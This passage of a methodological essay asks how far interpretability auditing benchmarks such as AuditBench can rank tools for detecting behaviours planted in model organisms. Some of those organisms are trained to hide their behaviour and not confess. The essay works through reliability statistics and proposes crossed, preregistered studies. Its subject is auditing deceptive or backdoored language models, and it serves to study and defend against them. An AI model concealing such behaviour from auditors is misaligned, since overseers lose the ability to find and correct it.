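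The contrast with lie detection arises partly because researchers tested the methods differently. Mueller and colleagues let each method find a new circuit for every task, using examples of that task. Most of the lie detectors were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe on each dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which left almost no differences to rank. A closer comparison would score the circuits found on one task on a different task, without a new search.

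## What benchmark results can support as claims of progress

Suppose a developer builds a new activation oracle, and it beats every other tool on an auditing benchmark. The developer might make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| This implementation scored higher on this suite | Enough repeated runs to rule out luck, with the same agent, judge and scoring rule for every tool |
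| The method is better on organisms of this kind | New behaviours, retrained organisms, and several implementations of each method, all tuned equally |
| The method is better at finding hidden behaviour | A lead that recurs across recipes, base models and suites, and over a strong black-box baseline |
| Auditors can now find hidden behaviour in deployed models | Rates of success and false alarm on behaviour that nobody planted, under the conditions of a real audit |

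Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a psychological test. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A:

M ∧ A → I

They advise researchers to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against those assumptions, and then narrow the inference to fit that evidence. Stronger claims usually need more assumptions, and each of the four claims can fail in its own way.

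Even when a paper claims only that one implementation scored higher than another, the lead may be due to chance. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in more than half of the resamples of the test data, a different model predicted grades best.

Generalizing a result from one implementation to the whole method assumes that other reasonable implementations would do about as well. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this assumption for probes meant to show how strongly a model represents being evaluated. A researcher builds such a probe by comparing activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with activations on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, combined them into 36 versions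 of the probe, and used them to score four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these scores. The probe ranked models rather than methods, and the four models came from one family, so they may not differ much. Still, many interpretability methods involve a choice of prompt, and a score from one wording may be weak evidence about the method.

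The claim about hidden behaviour in general fails if the method leads only on models trained with one recipe. It can also fail if the method leads on every suite, because if they all use narrow fine-tuning, the method could win by recovering the subject of the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this kind of problem as one of content validity, which is whether a benchmark represents the task it stands for.

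The claim about deployed models concerns how well a tool works rather than how it ranks, and the best tool available may still be poor. False alarms also matter for this claim, but every target in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates do not show how often an agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Suppose 5% of deployed models have a hidden behaviour, and a tool flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 17%, of the models it flags have a hidden behaviour. A tool with a lower success rate but far fewer false alarms might be much more useful.

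### Rankings of language models

Benchmarks of model capability have a longer record, which is partly encouraging. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main test of image classifiers. When a team rebuilt its test set in 2019, accuracy fell by about 11–14%, but the classifiers' ranking stayed the same. The ranking also mostly held on other image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better, but not about how accurate it will be elsewhere. If auditing benchmarks behaved the same way, they could support the claim that a method is better at finding hidden behaviour, but not the claim about deployed models.

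Language models have been harder to rank. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between benchmarks. Two models picked at random therefore keep their order from one benchmark to another about 76% of the time. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks for the same skill, averaging 0.55 between the two for mathematics.

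They suspected that some models had seen more material resembling a given test during training. To remove this advantage, they used a method they call train-before-test, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it. For each benchmark, every model got the same data, up to 50,000 examples, and the same choice of three learning rates, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models in total. The average tau rose to 0.76, so a random pair of models keeps its order from one benchmark to another 88% of the time. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose to 0.84.

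If scores are roughly normal, tau values of 0.52 and 0.76 correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93. Under the earlier score model, the variance from interaction and noise fell from about 37% of the variance between models to about 8%. Unequal preparation apparently explains most of what had looked like models being good at different things.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning revealed the common order rather than creating it. Among models without chat training, ranking them by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave an order that agreed well with the later rankings (an average tau of 0.78). The agreement was weaker for chat-trained models, at 0.51.

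### What would equal preparation mean for tools?

The closest equivalent for interpretability would be to give every developer the same practice models from each suite, with the answers and the same tuning budget, and then score the tools on other behaviours from that suite. *AuditBench* did part of this, but none of its 12 practice models had been trained with KTO not to confess. Equal preparation would require practice models from each of the four groups.

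Rankings agreed well in the circuit-finding benchmark MIB, where every method could use examples from each new task. But using such examples can also make a test so easy that the methods can't be ranked, as happened when Natarajan and colleagues retrained their lie-detection probe on each dataset.

The analogy is doubtful. Someone choosing a language model can often fine-tune it for the job, so a ranking after preparation describes performance they can get. An auditor of a new system has no practice organisms known to resemble it, so the ranking without preparation may be more relevant, even if it is less consistent.

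It is also unclear what counts as the same preparation for each method. Fine-tuning does much the same thing to any language model, but interpretability methods differ in how much they can be tuned. The logit lens has little to adjust besides the layer, whereas an activation oracle can learn from a million examples. Training on practice organisms could also lead the oracle to recognise quirks of the suite, such as a tendency for targets trained on documents to recite them.

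A correlation as high as 0.93 is also unlikely for interpretability methods. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things. Interpretability methods have no obvious equivalent of size, so their general quality may vary less, which would lower the correlation even if preparation were equal.

It would still be useful to compare the methods after tuning them equally. If their rankings then agree much better across benchmarks, unequal tuning probably caused much of the earlier disagreement. If agreement does not improve much, and the scores still vary enough to rank the methods, the methods are probably good at detecting different things.

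### Averaging over benchmarks

A developer can also reduce the effect of interaction by testing on more benchmarks and averaging. A method's general quality contributes fully to the average, while independent interactions and noise partly cancel. Averaging over J benchmarks divides their variance by J, so

reliability of the average = Var(m) / (Var(m) + (Var(x) + Var(e))/J)

This is the expected correlation between averages from two separate sets of J benchmarks. With the earlier variances of 4 for methods, 6 for interaction and 2 for noise, the correlation is 4/12, or 0.33, with one benchmark per set. It rises to 0.50 with two, 0.67 with four and 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, with eight.

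An average with a reliability of 0.80 still predicts results on a new benchmark poorly, because the new benchmark has its own interaction and noise. The expected correlation between the average and a ninth benchmark is 4/√(5 × 12), or 0.52. Even an average over infinitely many benchmarks would reach only 0.58. So even when there is good evidence that a method is better in general, it can still often lose to a weaker method on a particular model.

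The formula assumes that each benchmark's interaction is independent of the others, which is wrong for organisms that share a recipe. Suppose, as before, that 4 of the 6 units of interaction belong to the recipe. With J organisms spread evenly over R recipes, the formula becomes

reliability = 4 / (4 + 4/R + (2 + 2)/J)

| Eight organisms from | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One recipe | 0.47 |
| Two recipes | 0.62 |
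| Four recipes | 0.73 |
| Eight recipes | 0.80 |

Eight organisms from one recipe provide less evidence than two independent benchmarks, and adding more from that recipe could never raise the reliability above 0.50. The developer might not notice the problem until someone changed the recipe, because averages from two sets of eight organisms with the same recipe would have an expected correlation of 8/8.5, or 0.94, which would make the ranking look extremely reliable.

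Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove the general result and measure its size for language-model agents, using about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. Agents depend on a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and different scaffolds can favour different models. On each benchmark, adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

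They also found that the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone on the same benchmarks. Auditing scores probably have the same problem, since each comes from a combination of a tool, an agent and particular settings. *AuditBench* could rank those combinations reliably without reliably ranking the methods behind them.

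Averaging scores across benchmarks does not remove flaws that all the benchmarks share. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a weighted average of reasoning tests is not automatically a measure of reasoning. Similarly, if eight suites all reward recovering the subject of the training data, their average will be a very reliable measure of how well a method recovers that subject.

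### A study that would measure transfer

No study has yet estimated these variances for interpretability methods. Existing results are hard to combine because each benchmark covers a different set of tools. CHIVE, for example, did not include gradient-based attribution, the best white-box approach on Pando.

The basic requirement is a crossed design, in which every method runs on every suite. Otherwise, a method's average depends partly on which suites its developer chose. One possible version would test two implementations each of ten methods, including a strong black-box interviewer. The organisms would cover four recipes, three base models and six behaviours, and researchers would train each combination twice with different random seeds, giving 144 organisms. Running the investigator four times for each implementation on each organism would take 20 × 144 × 4, or 11,520 audits. *AuditBench*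 took 11,648, so this number is manageable.

Making the organisms would be harder. Those trained to show the same behaviour would need to express it at matching rates. Szablewski and colleagues got almost all of their trained organisms within 6 percentage points of the integrated model on held-out prompts, which seems a reasonable standard. Researchers could also report the general-ability scores that Wang and colleagues propose, without using them to exclude organisms. Integrated training requires the original preference data, which few developers publish, so the base models would probably be small.

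Testing two implementations of each method would help show whether a high score comes from the method itself or from one implementation of it. Noël found that choices left out of published descriptions, such as whether to drop certain tokens before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in probe scores, more than any other source in the study's design. Ideally, different teams would write the two implementations, with equal tuning budgets and the same practice organisms.

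Rankings should include the black-box interviewer alongside the tools, because otherwise a tool may get credit for revealing what a good question would have revealed. Reporting each tool's uplift over the interviewer would show which tools are worth using, though it would not change their order on a given suite, since it subtracts the same number from every score.

At least one suite should stay unseen until the methods are final. Another group should build it, using a recipe that no developer has practised on. Before anyone opens it, the researchers should register a prediction, including what result would count against it.

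Predicting the full ranking of methods on one new suite would be a weak test. With ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, but with the invented variances, the expected correlation between an average over eight benchmarks and one new suite is only 0.52. Holding back four suites with different recipes and averaging their scores would raise the expected correlation to 4/√(5 × 6), or 0.73. With only one unseen suite, it would be better to register a few specific predictions, such as that the oracle will beat the interviewer by at least five points.

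Ten methods is also close to the minimum for estimating variances. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly analyzed safety scores from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is so wide that the ranking could be useless or very good, and a study of five interpretability tools might well be just as uninformative.

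Preregistration is already practical in interpretability. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a study of how analysts' choices affect circuit-finding in one small model, GPT-2, on one task. Mahale fixed the thresholds and drafted an abstract for either outcome before running 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published work. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour comes from and how many components it involves.

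Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the usable combinations, was that the behaviour is in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is in the late layers. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so the exact figures depend on which ones did. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their location, the disagreement fell to 27%, which was lower than for random circuits but still above the registered threshold of 20%.

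### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

A crossed study could also test whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to do this in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several qualities, each in several ways, and compare all the correlations. (A "method" here is a way of measuring, not an interpretability method.)

Suppose researchers score a set of tools on two qualities, finding a hidden behaviour and predicting how a changed prompt would affect it. They measure both on transcript-trained organisms and again on integrated ones. These invented numbers are correlations across tools, with reliabilities in brackets:

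| | Finding, transcripts | Predicting, transcripts | Finding, integrated | Predicting, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, transcripts | (0.85) | | | |
| Predicting, transcripts | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Finding, integrated | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Predicting, integrated | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Scores for the same quality should agree across the two kinds of organism, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. These correlations are positive but low, at 0.35 for finding and 0.30 for predicting. Scores for different qualities should agree less, which is discriminant validity. Their correlations are indeed lower when the organisms also differ, at 0.20 and 0.15. But when the organisms are the same, they are 0.70 and 0.65, about twice as high as those for the same quality on different organisms. The tests therefore mostly measure how well a tool suits a recipe.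 From a tool's score for finding behaviour in transcript-trained models, a developer could estimate its other scores on those models better than its score for finding behaviour elsewhere.

With ten tools, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.36 to 0.80. A real matrix would therefore need far more tools, or very large differences, to support a conclusion.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used more data and found a similar pattern in tests of language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed poorly. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept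 did (0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement.

One example is BBQ, a common test of social bias. It includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, when the text mentions only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

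Most auditing benchmarks use a language-model judge, so two of them may rank tools in the same order only because their judges give higher scores to fluent, specific descriptions. Agreement would be more convincing if one of the benchmarks were scored another way, for instance by how well a tool's output predicts the target model's answers.

### How much should a tool have to prove?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which are stricter standards than a ranking can meet. They imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that is active when it does. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and only the first would show bias. Both explanations fit such data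 equally well, so researchers need new cases for which the explanations predict different neuron activity.

Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards and find that none meets all three. SAEs, for example, fail on reproducibility, while probes pass on reproducibility but get only a "maybe" on the other two. These are judgements based on earlier work, not measurements, and good and bad studies probably differ more than the families do. But the standards also suit rankings. A claim that one method is better becomes falsifiable when the method's developer names an unseen benchmark suite and the margin by which the method should win on it. The claim is reproducible if another team's implementation gives the same order.

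*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that the type of evidence limits the type of claim it can support. If activations at some layer predict when a model will refuse a request, that shows only that refusal can be read from the layer. If changing those activations leads to more refusals, that shows a causal effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it accepted. Likewise, a high rank for naming planted behaviours does not show that a tool can identify causes, and the tools tested on CHIVE gave no measurable help in identifying them.

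On a more lenient view, an imperfect benchmark can still expose useless tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, and that honesty steering was consistently harmful. Narrow fine-tuning tends to make behaviour easier to find, so if a tool fails even on these targets, its results give no reason to use it in a harder audit. This is a good argument, and it doesn't require the ranking of the better tools to carry over.

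But negative claims also need assumptions. A poor result may come from a bad implementation, as it partly did for SAEs in *AxBench*, or from an agent that ignores the tool. In the Fragile Families Challenge, all 160 models predicted life outcomes poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Later interviews with families revealed causes that the survey had never measured, such as one teenager's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Similarly, if every current tool failed on a benchmark, that would not show that the information is missing from the model's activations.

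Others think general rankings are the wrong goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions it makes possible. By that standard, a tool that does one job well would not need a general rank.

The Petri results in *AuditBench* give this view some support. Agents given Petri's summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs overall, compared with 35.5% for the default agent, so Petri ranks below using no tool. But they identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. They were worse at identifying a concern for animal welfare, with 37 successes compared with the default agent's 60.

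If runs succeed independently at these rates, an auditor who does one run with Petri and one without would find the deference 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two default runs. Both plans would almost always find the concern for animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues picked out these two behaviours to show the contrast, so the average gain over all 14 is probably smaller. The example still shows that a tool's rank alone can be a poor guide to what it adds to a set of tools.

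Specialised tools also need some evidence of transfer. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar suggestion, that users of language models should just choose a benchmark close to their own application. They reply that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that even benchmarks for the same skill often give conflicting results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri is good at finding behaviour that emerges over several turns of conversation. This claim is narrower than calling Petri the best auditing tool, but it still needs testing on new behaviours of that kind, planted in other ways.
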